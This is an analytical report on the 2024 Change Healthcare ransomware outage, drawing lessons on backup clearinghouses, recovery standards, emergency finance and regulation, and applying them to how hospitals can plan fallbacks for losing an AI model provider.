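Kathy Castor, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that questioned Witty, argued that monitoring might have flagged the unusual activity (Castor, 2024, *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*). This is reasonable, but an alarm helps only if staff act on it and find every way the intruders have created to get back in.

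Network segmentation divides a company's systems so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the others. At Change, the intruders reached the Active Directory server, which manages accounts across the company. Their ransomware then infected Windows machines and machines running ESXi, which lets one physical computer do the work of many servers. Wyden argued that access to a single remote login server should never have led to damage on this scale, and that companies should isolate their most sensitive servers.

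It is unclear how well such internal barriers would have held, because an intruder who controls a company's user accounts can often grant themselves permission to cross them. In October 2024, Wyden (2024) complained that UnitedHealth had still not explained how the intruders gained their extra privileges, or whether auditors had warned about the method.

Segmentation might not have prevented the shutdown either, since UnitedHealth disconnected Change's data centres before it knew where the criminals had entered. It would probably have helped most a few days later. If pharmacy claims had run on a separate network with separate accounts, for example, UnitedHealth could have checked and reconnected that network first.

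### Restoring service sooner

Witty told Congress that the attack had locked Change's backup systems and called this "the root cause" of the slow recovery, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But UnitedHealth said in its later written answers that Change had been able to restore services from backups made before the attack.

The two statements are compatible if Witty meant standby machines and the written answers meant stored data. Change had duplicate servers in separate data centres, which would have kept it running if one centre had lost power, but the ransomware affected the duplicates too. Some older copies of the data survived, but Change had no clean machines to load them onto.

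Better-protected data would therefore have solved only part of the problem. Suppose a company needs 14 days to build a clean data centre, 4 days to load its data and 10 days to test everything. A better backup that halves the loading time shortens the outage from 28 days to 26. Having a clean data centre ready in advance instead shortens it to 14 days.

Rehearsing the recovery could reduce the testing time. Before UnitedHealth brought each service back, it had to change keys and passwords, restore the data, have at least two outside companies scan the system, and run security tests. It also sent about 11,000 clean devices to staff and contractors. A company that has practised these steps knows which systems must come back first and who has to approve each one.

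Change's own recovery is the best evidence that a different design would have helped. Witty testified that the company restored its cloud-based systems within days, while the services on its own servers took far longer. Both groups of systems had the same attackers and the same owner repairing them. The comparison is imperfect because some of the older technology dated back 40 years and would have been harder to restore wherever it ran. Moving to the cloud also doesn't protect a backup if the same stolen account can delete it.

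A standby clearing system would have helped customers even while Change was being rebuilt. UnitedHealth said it used "Optum's back-up system" to help some care providers carry on without interruption, which shows that the idea works, but it did not say how many. To replace Change, a standby system would have needed its own accounts, enough capacity for about half the country's claims, and working connections to the payers. Few companies would pay for an idle system of that size, so a more realistic design is two separate systems that share the work every day, each with enough spare capacity to take on the other's most urgent work.

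### Keeping customers working

North Country Healthcare, in New Hampshire, sent 98% to 99% of its claims through Change. Its chief information officer said it did so because CMS recommends using a single clearinghouse, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What healthcare learned from the Change hack*. After the attack, North Country had to send some claims on paper and choose a new clearinghouse within days. Having a second clearinghouse already connected would have spared it much of this work.

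A second clearinghouse helps more when it reaches more of a practice's payers. The practice in the earlier cash example earns $10,000 a day, spends $9,000 and has $90,000 in reserve. If it loses 70% of its income, the reserve lasts 15 days. A second clearinghouse that reaches enough payers to reduce the loss to 40% would extend that to 30 days. The practice can't reduce the loss further if the remaining payers accept claims only through Change.

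Payers could have fixed this by accepting claims from at least two clearinghouses that did not depend on each other. If that had reduced the practice's loss to 10%, the practice would still have received $9,000 a day and would not have touched its reserve. Change's exclusive contracts prevented some payers from doing this, and waiving them after the attack did not create the missing connections. Open payer connections were probably the most useful of the measures that would have kept customers working, because one payer's decision protects every practice that bills it.

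Cash and credit give a practice time to find another route, though they don't restore any service. In the same example, a reserve of $225,000 would last 37.5 days without a second clearinghouse and 75 days with one. A new connection could take 60 to 90 days, so the reserve would last long enough only if the practice had a second clearinghouse and the new connection took less than 75 days.

Credit works best when a bank has agreed to it beforehand, because a lender may not be able to judge the need during an emergency. Fox's *UHG says it's rebuilding Change Healthcare with cloud-based security* reports that Balance Physical Therapy, a practice with six therapists in Washington State, received $70 in UnitedHealth's first round of loans. Its owners mortgaged their home to pay rent and staff. UnitedHealth's CEO, Andrew Witty, admitted that the company had "massively undershot" and explained that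 it could not see what other insurers normally paid the practice. The practice's own bank could have seen those deposits. At a fee of 0.5% a year, keeping a $300,000 credit line open would cost the practice $1,500 a year.

### Recovery standards in finance

Major central counterparties have a recovery objective of two hours, far less time than Change took to recover. But the objective doesn't guarantee that a firm could recover from ransomware that quickly.

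A clearinghouse needs to restore some services faster than others. A pharmacy has to know within minutes whether an insurer will pay for a drug, but most practices can wait several days to send a claim. In the cash example, even the practice with the smaller reserve could survive for two weeks. Meeting a target of a few hours for pharmacy claims and insurance checks, and of three or four days for medical claims, would have prevented most of the harm at a much lower cost than meeting a two-hour target for everything.

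Banks also share backup arrangements. The Office of Financial Research recommends schemes such as Sheltered Harbor, in which banks keep protected copies of customers' account data outside their own networks so customers can regain access to their money if a bank's systems fail. It suggests that smaller firms use cloud services or agree to act as each other's backup.

Such a scheme would need some changes to work for medical claims. A clearinghouse mostly passes messages along, so a rival taking over its customers would need their registrations with payers more than their old claims. A protected, shared record of those registrations might have saved weeks of work in 2024 if payers had agreed to honour it.

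### What happened when banks lost a shared supplier

In *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* (2022), Kotidis and Schreft, then economists at the Federal Reserve, measured how much preparation helped in a similar attack on a supplier to banks. The supplier, a technology company, went offline for several days after it discovered intruders. More than 50 banks and other institutions had used it to send payments through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for transfers between banks. The paper omits the attack's date and exact length to keep the company's identity secret.

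A fuller version, *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (2023), explains the method. The economists had confidential records of individual Fedwire payments and a list of the supplier's customers. They compared each bank's payments with those on the same weekday a week earlier, and then calculated:

effect of the attack = change at the supplier's customers − change at other banks.

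They also compared payments sent to the same receiving bank on the same day, so that an unusually quiet day at that bank would not distort the result.

| Period | Fall in number of payments | Fall in value of payments |
|---|---|---|
| First day, all customers | 33% | 46% |
| Middle days, all customers | 13% | 20% |
| Last day, all customers | 11% | 18% |
| Last day, customers probably still cut off | 27% | 46% |

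The customers would have sent no payments without another way to reach Fedwire, so the economists conclude that contingency plans reduced the disruption by more than half. This may overstate the benefit, because their estimates are averages across pairs of banks, and the total value of the customers' payments fell by 72% on the first day. By that measure, the plans preserved just over a quarter of the usual value. The 72% figure does not account for changes at other banks, but the fall was about as large when the economists compared it with earlier weeks and with the previous year.

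The plans cost little but were awkward to use. Staff could enter payments on a website or phone them in, usually no more than three per call. They needed advance permission and the right security tokens and keywords. Only 74% of the customers sent any payments on the first day, compared with the usual 93%. Later in the day the customers gave priority to larger payments, and the Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open into the evening. The longer hours reduced the estimated fall in the value of payments from 51% to 46%.

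The attack also affected banks that had never used the supplier, because they received less money from those that had. A bank's incoming payments fell by about 0.7% on the first day for each additional percentage point of them that normally came from the supplier's customers. Small banks became more likely to borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window, a standing source of emergency loans. Some larger banks borrowed in the market, and the largest used their reserves. These banks then sent payments in the evening to catch up, which helped stop the shortage from spreading further.

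This protection came mostly from simpler ways to reach Fedwire, which was still running. Almost none of it came from a second supplier, which the banks had not kept because the services were expensive and worked poorly together. In health care, Change was the hub that had failed, so the closest equivalent would be a payer's own website or a direct connection to the payer. A practice would have to register for these before an outage, just as the banks needed permission in advance.

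Banks that had already set up access to the discount window and pledged collateral could borrow on the first day, while care providers had to wait 17 days for Medicare to begin offering advances.

The study is a weaker guide to a long outage. The supplier's customers normally sent only 0.7% of the value on Fedwire, and the attack lasted days rather than months. The study also leaves unclear how well small organisations would cope. The 2023 version found that a bank's size made almost no difference to its ability to send payments, but the published article reports that large banks did better (Kotidis and Schreft, 2025). Most of the supplier's customers were fairly large banks, with more staff to enter payments manually than a medical practice has to print claims.

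### Did UnitedHealth's ownership make things better or worse?

Critics in Congress blamed UnitedHealth's size. Wyden called the attack a warning about "too-big-to-fail megacorporations", and Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted the company broken up, according to Gilbert and Diamond in *UnitedHealth CEO faces grilling from Congress over Change Healthcare hack*. Two weeks before the hearings, Witty defended the purchase to financial analysts, arguing that UnitedHealth's ownership of Change mattered to the whole country. He said UnitedHealth had resolved the attack faster than anyone could have imagined an independent Change doing.

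Change was already dominant before the merger, and Witty said that the security risk existed before it too. This is probably true of the portal, which was an old Change system, but UnitedHealth then had 16 months to protect it. The company employed more than 1,300 people in security and spent about $300 million a year on security. On 1 May 2024, ten weeks after the attack, Witty testified that all the company's external-facing systems had multi-factor authentication. If UnitedHealth could do this in ten weeks, it is hard to see why it had not done so before the attack.

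Witty's case is much stronger for what followed the attack. UnitedHealth eventually lent care providers about $9 billion. An independent Change could not have lent anything close to that, since the whole company had sold for only about $13 billion. Optum's system and UnitedHealth's influence with its suppliers may have helped too. It is less certain that UnitedHealth's ownership made the technical repair faster, because an independent company could also have hired Mandiant and the other experts.

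UnitedHealth's ownership probably softened the financial harm, but the company missed a good chance to prevent the attack. Blocking the merger would not have added multi-factor authentication to the portal. To avoid missing the same chance, a buyer could set a deadline, before the purchase closes, for protecting every outside login to the company it is buying.

### What hospitals changed, and what it costs

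Reid Health, the Indiana health system whose payments the outage delayed, now uses more than one clearinghouse. It also requires vendors to name their subcontractors and undergo security audits, according to Becker's Hospital Review. It introduced multi-factor authentication, segmentation and real-time monitoring within its own network. The extra clearinghouses would have helped when Change went down, and Reid might have learned from the subcontractor list where it had no backup. The network changes protect Reid from an attack on its own computers and would have made no difference during the Change outage.

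Such a list can reveal unexpected dependencies. The attack affected a few minor services at Our Lady Health System in Louisiana, which had not known that Change had recently acquired those services. A hospital therefore has to update its list whenever a supplier has a new owner.

Many organisations seem to have put more effort into checking suppliers than into replacing them. The research firm KLAS and the consultancy Bain surveyed 150 care providers and payers, and about 70% of the providers said the attack had affected them. In response, 43% audited their vendors, 44% audited their internal systems and 38% spent more on security software, according to *Hospitals confront long-term strain from Change Healthcare hack* (Becker's Hospital Review). An audit may reveal a weak supplier, but it doesn't give a hospital another way to send claims.

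Rob Stuart argues that health care has largely rebuilt the same vulnerable structure (Stuart, 2026, *Strategic redundancy is the lesson health care still hasn't learned*). He runs a rival clearinghouse and would gain if more customers bought a second connection. There appears to be no national count of how many care providers now have a second connection. But Stuart is right that a backup has to be working before it is needed. A practice can make sure of this by sending some claims through the second clearinghouse every week, if its contracts allow it.

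The cost of a backup clearinghouse is a serious obstacle for small practices. John Riggi of the American Hospital Association warned that one may carry "a hefty price tag", and it may not cover every transaction, because a rule allows only one registration for some of them. One practice estimated that setting up a backup would cost $10,000, or $2,000 a year over five years. Fees and staff time might add $3,000 a year, bringing the total to $5,000 a year. If a long outage would cost the practice $50,000 in overtime and interest, the backup pays for itself only if such outages happen at least once every ten years. For a practice that would otherwise have to close, the backup is worth buying even if such outages are much rarer.

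## How can an organisation prepare to lose its model provider?

An organisation can prepare for most AI outages cheaply by deciding in advance which tasks can wait and who will do the rest by hand. A second model is worth the expense mainly for tasks that are urgent or too large for staff to take over.

### List the tasks and decide how long each can wait

Suppose a hospital sends insurers 200 prior-authorisation requests each working day. An AI tool finds the evidence in the patient's record and drafts the request, and five members of staff check and send the drafts. A request takes 12 minutes of staff time with the tool and 30 without it, so in an eight-hour day the five can send 200 requests with the tool but only 80 by hand. These figures are illustrative, and a hospital could measure its own in a few days.

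The hospital first lists every task that uses a model. Shelby recommends recording each AI component behind an important service, including those inside purchased products. Forrester advises asking vendors which models their products contain and whether they have tested a fallback. The list should also name the exact model each tool calls, because some tools switch to the newest model automatically. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns companies with such tools to pay particular attention. Such a tool could have switched to Fable 5 on its release in June 2026 and stopped working three days later, when Anthropic suspended access.

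Next, the hospital sets a recovery time objective for each task. About 30 of the day's 200 requests might have to go out within an hour, while the rest can wait one working day. Shelby argues that AI needs a limit on errors as well as downtime. The hospital could run 100 old requests with known answers through the tool each morning and treat the tool as failed if it gets more than five wrong.

When the hospital adds up the list for each model provider, it may find that it has counted the same people twice. If the five are also supposed to choose billing codes by hand, they can't do both jobs when one outage stops both tools.

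### Which fallback survives which failure?

The minutes in this table are guesses that a hospital would replace with its own test results. The last column is based on an assumed cost of $50 an hour for extra staff time.

| Fallback | Survives the loss of one model? | Survives the loss of the whole model provider? | Survives a data-centre failure? | Minutes per request | Extra staff cost per day |
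|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same company | Usually | No | Only if it also runs elsewhere | 13 | $167 |
| Rival's model | Yes | Yes | Only if it runs elsewhere | 15 | $500 |
| Open-weight model on rented machines | Yes | Yes | Only if the machines are elsewhere | 16 | $667 |
| Open-weight model on the hospital's own machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | 16 | $667 |
| Simpler software | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24 | $2,000 |
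| Staff working by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | 30 | $3,000 |

An older model from the same provider is the easiest fallback because the hospital already has the account and the contract. It would have worked when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, but would have helped much less on 3 September, when older Claude models failed too.

It is also useless if the model provider closes the customer's account. In April 2026 a company with more than 60 Claude accounts lost them all, apparently because an automated system flagged it by mistake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude*. The company complained that it could appeal only through an online form. A rival's model would have worked well as a fallback, because no other customers were competing for the rival's spare capacity.

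Government orders are harder to plan for. Forrester warns that moving to a European or Chinese company replaces one government's control with another's, though it suggests considering foreign companies as backups. Nobody can remotely switch off an open-weight model that a hospital has downloaded, but a law could still forbid its use.

Simpler software might be a template that fills in the patient's details and shows the insurer's checklist, while staff write the medical argument. Many organisations have something like this but scrap it when they buy an AI tool. Shelby gives the example of a financial firm that replaces its rule-based system for monitoring transactions with an AI model. If the firm doesn't maintain the old rules, it will have no working system to fall back on if the model becomes unavailable.

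A hospital that bought its drafting tool from a vendor can't add a second model itself, so its own fallbacks are to switch to another product, use simpler software or have staff do the drafting.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, found that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026.

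Open models may lag further behind in real work than on public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers can't easily train for. Even a ten-month lag matters little for a backup if last year's models were good enough for the task.

Using the model costs very little compared with staff time. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. If each request needs 30,000 tokens of records and 1,500 tokens of draft, 200 requests a day cost $15 with Kimi and $30 with Opus.

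Those are prices for Moonshot's own service, which few American hospitals could use for patients' records. Running the model privately takes several specialised chips. At an assumed $30 an hour, a suitable server would cost about $263,000 to keep running all year. Renting one for ten hours a day over 15 working days would cost $4,500, but servers may be unavailable just after a large model provider has failed.

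A small model on cheaper machines might be an adequate backup. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) adapted the tools and instructions around three small models to seven repetitive business tasks, which significantly improved results in 16 of the 21 combinations of model and task. The best of the adapted models reached 89% of a large model's performance at 96% lower cost. The method worked better on less varied tasks, so it suits prior-authorisation requests, but someone has to adapt the tools and instructions before the outage.

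### Why can a swap fail?

Verint, which sells customer-service software, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers 5.3 million queries a month, because the model was nearing the end of its life. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tested 11 candidates that had already passed its checks on privacy, bias, licensing and cost. Two failed because they could not reliably produce the output format that Verint's software needed. Another had the same problem until the team added examples to its prompt. The team rejected three more because they weren't clearly more accurate than the old model, and one because it was too slow.

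Verint chose two of the remaining five models, because its main choice, the open-weight Qwen3-32B, could not process files. Both were about 5 to 10 percentage points more accurate than Claude 3 Haiku, as one might expect from newer models. The old prompt worked about as well on the second model as prompts rewritten for it. This is encouraging, but Verint was making a planned change and had time to reject the models that didn't fit.

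Other tests suggest that old prompts usually, but not always, work on a new model. On a test of reasoning about short texts, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that giving a model a prompt tuned for a different one lowered its accuracy by 1.4% on average and left about 90% of its answers unchanged. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested 49 such transfers on chess puzzles and found that 31 improved results and 16 worsened them. The prompt that had most improved its own model's results worsened those of five of the seven other models, so a closely tuned prompt may be a poor choice for reuse in an emergency. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a more difficult move to newer OpenAI models, in which prompts grew from a few lines to a page.

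Agents are harder to move because they also operate software. *When Agents Fail* (2026) notes that a tool that one model uses easily may be difficult for another. Earlier research cited in *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) found that weaker models are more sensitive to the software around them. A cheap fallback may therefore need more adaptation than an expensive one.

Models also differ in how reliably they follow instructions. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) found that three models' compliance rates under pressure differed by 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points. At 200 requests a day, a gap of 3.3 points would mean six or seven more responses a day that broke an instruction.

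Switching to another model may work technically but still be unlawful or break a promise to patients. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 forbids customers from processing protected health information unless they have signed a separate healthcare addendum, which covers only some services. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check their data restrictions, validation procedures and industry rules before they move work to another model. A hospital that opens an account during an outage would have to do all this while requests piled up.

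### Can the staff still do the work?

Shelby calls a manual fallback "fictional" if the organisation has not kept up the old process. Shelby argues this without measuring it, but a hospital can easily measure how many requests its own staff can send by hand. If two of the five staff joined after the tool arrived and need 45 minutes for each request, the team will send about 69 a day instead of 80.

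Regular practice would help. If all five work by hand for half a day each quarter, they send 40 requests in that time instead of 100. Sending the other 60 with the tool then takes 12 hours of overtime, which costs $600 a quarter, or $2,400 a year.

Practice can't replace people who have left. Without the tool, the hospital would need 13 people to send 200 requests a day. If it once had 13 and cut the team to five, it needs a way to bring in extra workers, such as colleagues from other departments who have practised the task.

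### Pricing a fallback by lost capability

Testing every possible fallback would take too long. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) offers a way to narrow the choice using published results from 452 benchmarks.

Hudson sorts the benchmarks by the kind of work they test, such as recording information. For each kind of work, it compares every pair of models on each benchmark that has scores for both, and the higher scorer wins. The wins and losses give each model an Elo rating, the type of score used to rank chess players. A benchmark counts for more if it still separates the best models and if it has scores for many recent models. Hudson then rescales the ratings so that the average model scores 50 and ten points equal one standard deviation.

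A model's score on a task is the average of its scores on the kinds of work the task involves. Suppose that prior-authorisation requests involve recording information and checking it against standards. If the hospital's main model scores 68 and 66 on these, its average is 67. A rival that scores 66 and 62 averages 64, so switching to it would lower the score by three points. Hudson suggests choosing the highest-scoring model from another company, provided its score is acceptably close to the main model's, and notes that losing two points is very different from losing ten.

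Small differences in rating may mean nothing, though, because an established model's rating can move by almost two points when Hudson updates the data, and a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. Few public benchmarks test compliance work, and Hudson developed the method for banks, so a hospital would have to choose the relevant kinds of work itself.

The ratings are therefore best for picking two or three candidates. Staff can then time themselves correcting each candidate's drafts of the same 100 old requests. If the rival's drafts take 15 minutes each instead of 12, using it costs $500 a day. If a weak model's drafts take more than 30 minutes to correct, the staff would be faster without it.

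Even this test needs preparation. Hudson notes that a bank must complete security, supplier and data-handling checks before it can try a new model on internal data. A hospital could start testing with invented patient records while it waits for approval.

### Who makes the switch, and when?

One person on each shift needs the authority to switch models. Switching too early wastes effort, because about half of the incidents in Chu and colleagues' study ended within an hour. The latest safe time to start the switch is the recovery time objective minus the time the switch takes. If routine requests can wait eight working hours and moving to the rival's model takes two, that person has to decide within six hours. Staff write the urgent requests by hand from the start of the outage.

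The hospital should also plan its return to the main model. It can rerun the 100 old requests, move a quarter of the work back for a day, and then move the rest if the results are normal. Greenberg Traurig recommends recording when access stopped and which substitute the company used. If the hospital later discovers that the fallback repeated a mistake, it can use that record to find every request the fallback drafted.

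Half-finished cases need extra care when an organisation switches models. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, switched models partway through long shopping, travel and research tasks. The new model tended to copy the habits in the old one's history. Weaker models generally did better after inheriting a stronger model's work, but stronger models did worse after inheriting a weaker one's.

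Summarising the weaker model's history before the stronger model took over recovered some of the loss. In one pairing, the stronger model's average score rose from 23.7 to 29.9, still below its score without a swap. When the weaker model took over instead, summarising the stronger model's history removed much of the benefit. If frontier models behave like the small and medium-sized ones in this study, a hospital should give a weaker fallback the full history of each case, and give the main model only a summary of the fallback's work once the main model is available again.

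### Three hours, three weeks and for good

In a three-hour outage, the hospital doesn't switch models. About 75 requests come in, and staff write 30 by hand, starting with the urgent ones. They process the other 45 once the tool returns, which takes nine hours of overtime and costs $450. Claude's website was down for about 13 hours in the 90 days to early September 2026. About a quarter of all hours are working hours, so the hospital might have one such outage every three months, costing $1,800 a year.

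In a three-week outage (15 working days), staff work by hand on the first day and then switch to the rival's model. The extra work costs $3,000 on the first day and $500 on each of the other 14, or $10,000 in total. If the hospital had not prepared and needed ten working days to approve and test the rival's model, the total would be $32,500.

The second figure also depends on the hospital finding 60 extra hours of skilled work a day. If it can't, it falls behind by 120 requests a day. After ten days, 1,200 requests are waiting, and some of the patients they concern can't start treatment.

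If the model provider never returns, the rival's model becomes the main one. A small difference in quality that costs the hospital an extra $500 a day would then cost $125,000 over 250 working days, so the hospital should spend some weeks improving its prompts and comparing other models. It also needs a new fallback.

The hospital should already have its own copies of its prompts, test cases and past requests. Under its agreement, OpenAI normally deletes a customer's content within 30 days after the contract ends.

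Losing a single model permanently is routine. Casey and colleagues report that Verint has had to replace retiring models roughly every 12 months. A hospital can use each planned replacement to practise for a sudden one.

### What can a contract do?

Contracts rarely guarantee that a model will stay available. Most let the provider suspend service to comply with regulations, according to *Who pulls the plug* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. OpenAI's agreement allows suspension when the law requires it, when the customer breaks the rules, or in a security emergency. OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to warn the customer first, but can act without notice if necessary.

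Anthropic can also suspend service if one of its own suppliers cuts it off, according to terms quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' contracts. Under these terms, Anthropic is not liable for a customer's losses from such a suspension. A hospital would therefore probably get no compensation if Anthropic lost a data centre it rented.

Service credits refund part of the fee when a service is available less often than promised. Compute Law Blog reports that large cloud companies usually promise 99% to 99.95% availability for AI services, and that credits are capped and are the customer's only remedy. A three-hour outage leaves a service available for 99.58% of a 30-day month, which breaks a 99.95% promise but not a 99% one. A hospital that pays $30 a working day for its model spends about $625 a month, so a 10% credit would be $62.50, compared with $450 in overtime. Customers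 may get no credit if the model's answers get worse, since Microsoft's promise for its OpenAI service covers only uptime.

A lawsuit would probably not recover much more. With some exceptions, OpenAI's agreement rules out claims for lost profits and limits other claims to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. For this hospital, the limit would be $7,500.

OpenAI promises to email customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to give 30 days' notice that it is leaving, so a hospital can use this right only if someone reads the account's email in that time. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* also reports this right in the August 2026 version of the terms.

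Contracts are more useful for learning about hidden suppliers. OpenAI's agreement lets its subcontractors handle customers' content, so a hospital should ask who they are. Forrester recommends requiring software vendors to list the AI models in their products and explain how they will announce changes. A hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs, when it can also ask for the results of the vendor's latest fallback test.

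### When is a backup not worth having?

In the hospital example, preparing the rival's model in advance saves $22,500 in a three-week outage. If approval and set-up cost $7,500, spread over three years, and testing costs $2,000 a year, the backup costs $4,500 a year. It pays for itself only if such an outage happens at least once every five years. No large model provider is known to have had its whole service fail for three weeks, so the saving in staff time alone probably doesn't justify a backup for this one task.

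If five similar tasks share the backup's approval and set-up, the cost for each falls to $2,500 a year, and one long outage every nine years is enough to recover it. The risk to patients is a stronger reason to pay for a backup. A hospital that couldn't find extra staff during an outage might reasonably buy one even if it expected never to recover the money.

Many tasks don't need a backup model. A hospital can write its staff newsletter a week late, for example, and Shelby recommends only ordinary monitoring for unimportant tasks that are easy to replace. A backup is also a waste of money if it would fail along with the main model or if nobody will test it. In those cases, the hospital would do better to spend the money on updating its old templates and keeping its staff in practice.

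## What can governments and regulators do about shared dependence?

Unlike a single hospital or bank, a government can find out how many organisations share a supplier and make that supplier show that it could recover from a failure. Britain and the EU have started to do both in finance, although Britain's list of critical suppliers includes neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. American health care still relies on voluntary maps of shared suppliers and a security rule that the government last revised in 2013.

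Four tools would each have reduced a different part of the harm in 2024. Mapping dependence would have shown which payers had no other route for claims. Direct oversight and minimum recovery standards might have prevented or shortened the outage, and standing emergency finance would have helped practices survive it.

### Finding out who depends on whom

A hospital knows which clearinghouse it uses and a clearinghouse knows its customers, but neither sees the whole network. The government's 2022 lawsuit had shown roughly how large Change was, but many care providers still did not know which payers they could reach only through it. Health organisations were largely unaware of such risks before the attack, and almost none had a plan for them, according to the *Health Industry Cybersecurity Sector Mapping and Risk Toolkit (SMART)* (2025), a guide from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an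 industry group that works with the government.

A regulator could have filled this gap by asking each payer which clearinghouses could deliver claims to it without a "hop" through a rival. If a payer named only one, everyone who billed it would have been warned. Children's National Hospital would have known before the attack that some of its insurers took claims only through Change, and regulators could have pressed those insurers to add a second route. The list would not have stopped the attack or created new connections itself.

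For AI, it would make more sense for regulators to question software vendors than hospitals, because a vendor knows which model its product uses and a hospital often doesn't. If 5,000 hospitals bought their AI tools from 200 vendors, regulators would learn more by asking the vendors than by asking all the hospitals.

The US health department began mapping single points of failure in 2024. Officials gave participants diagrams of the connections between companies in the health care supply chain, according to *HHS targets single points of failure in healthcare cybersecurity* in Becker's Hospital Review. In February 2026 Charlee Hess, who directs the department's cybersecurity work for the sector, said the attack had revealed third-party risks "lurking in our health care system", according to CyberScoop.

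More than 80 health organisations, government bodies and advisers produced the Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide, which contains 17 maps of functions ranging from the blood supply to claims and payments. The council removes sensitive details from the public versions and vets anyone who asks for the full ones, presumably because a list of weak points would also help criminals. Nobody has to use the maps, and they do not treat AI as a separate component.

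The group chose what to map partly by checking whether one or two vendors supplied more than 90% of a service (Health Sector Coordinating Council, 2025). Change, with about half of medical claims, would not have met that test by itself. Neither would the market for AI models, where the three largest providers together have about 80% to 88%. The group mapped claims anyway, but a regulator that relied on market share alone could miss a provider like Change. A better test would be how many customers have no alternative and how long they would need to set one up.

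Voluntary mapping also depends on staff and money. The federal government scaled back some of its cybersecurity programmes in 2025 and ended an advisory council through which it had worked with industry, according to the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

Financial regulators in Europe can instead require firms to provide the information. EU financial firms keep registers of their technology suppliers, which regulators used to decide which suppliers were critical. British firms will have to report incidents and third-party arrangements from 18 March 2027, according to *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer.

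### What is binding in American health care?

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, already sets binding standards for protecting electronic health information. It applies to payers, clearinghouses, most care providers and their "business associates", the companies that handle patients' information for them. Change was therefore subject to the rule when the criminals broke in.

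In December 2024 the health department (HHS) proposed a much stricter version. HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* lists the changes, several of which match weaknesses at Change:

| Proposed requirement | Likely effect if it had applied in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication, with limited exceptions | Would very probably have stopped the intruders, if Change had complied |
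| Network segmentation and separate controls for backups | Might have limited the damage and sped up the repair |
| Written procedures for restoring certain systems within 72 hours | Would have made Change plan for a loss on this scale |
| An audit of compliance every year | Might have found the unprotected portal |
| Notice to customers within 24 hours of activating a contingency plan | Little, because customers noticed the outage at once |

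The 72-hour requirement is weaker than it sounds because a company could write good procedures and still miss the deadline. Change's written policy on multi-factor authentication did not protect its portal, so the proposed audits and tests may matter more than the written plans.

Nothing in the department's summary would make payers accept claims from a second clearinghouse. In June 2026, FDD, a Washington national security research institute, was still telling the government that clearinghouses were "of particular concern" (FDD, 2026).

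None of the proposed changes is in force. The department received nearly 5,000 comments on them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026) reports that the department had expected to finish the rule in May 2026 but now classes it as a "long-term action" projected for July 2027. Such dates are nonbinding planning estimates, according to Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026).

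HHS's proposed rule, *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), would take effect 60 days after the final version is published, and organisations would then have another 180 days to comply. If HHS publishes the final rule in July 2027, as it estimates, organisations will have to comply by about March 2028, four years after the attack.

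A model provider that handles patients' records for a hospital would probably count as a business associate, so the new rule would cover some AI services. But a 24-hour deadline for notice would be too long for a typical AI outage, which lasts a few hours.

Bills in Congress would have gone further. Senator Mark Warner's Health Care Cybersecurity Improvement Act, introduced in March 2024, would have required care providers to meet minimum security standards to receive Medicare advances after a cyberattack. If the attack had struck a provider's supplier, the supplier would have had to meet the standards too. A medical practice might then have lost its advance because Change had left a portal unprotected, which would have punished the practice for its supplier's failure.

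In September 2024 Warner and Wyden introduced the Health Infrastructure Security and Accountability Act. It would have required yearly audits and tests of whether companies could restore service promptly, and would have confirmed the health department's power to make advance payments after an attack. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### Emergency money that is ready in advance

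In the earlier cash example, a practice that loses 70% of its income uses up the smaller reserve in 15 days, two days before Medicare's advances came.

A standing scheme could give care providers prearranged credit like that available to banks at the Federal Reserve. Providers would register in advance, Medicare would set each one's limit from its past claims, and lending would open automatically once a large clearinghouse had been down for, say, three days. If Medicare supplies 30% of the example practice's income, a loan equal to 30 days of Medicare payments would be $90,000, enough to cover another 15 days of losses. The practice would then last 30 days in total, roughly until Change's largest claims systems came back.

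Private insurers would have to take part if the medical practice needed to stay open longer, since they owe it most of the missing money. Early registration would also help small rural hospitals, many of which received no advance in 2024 despite heavy losses.

Emergency lending would help much less in an AI outage, because a hospital that lost access to its AI model would usually run short of staff time before it ran short of cash.

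### Critical suppliers in Britain and the EU

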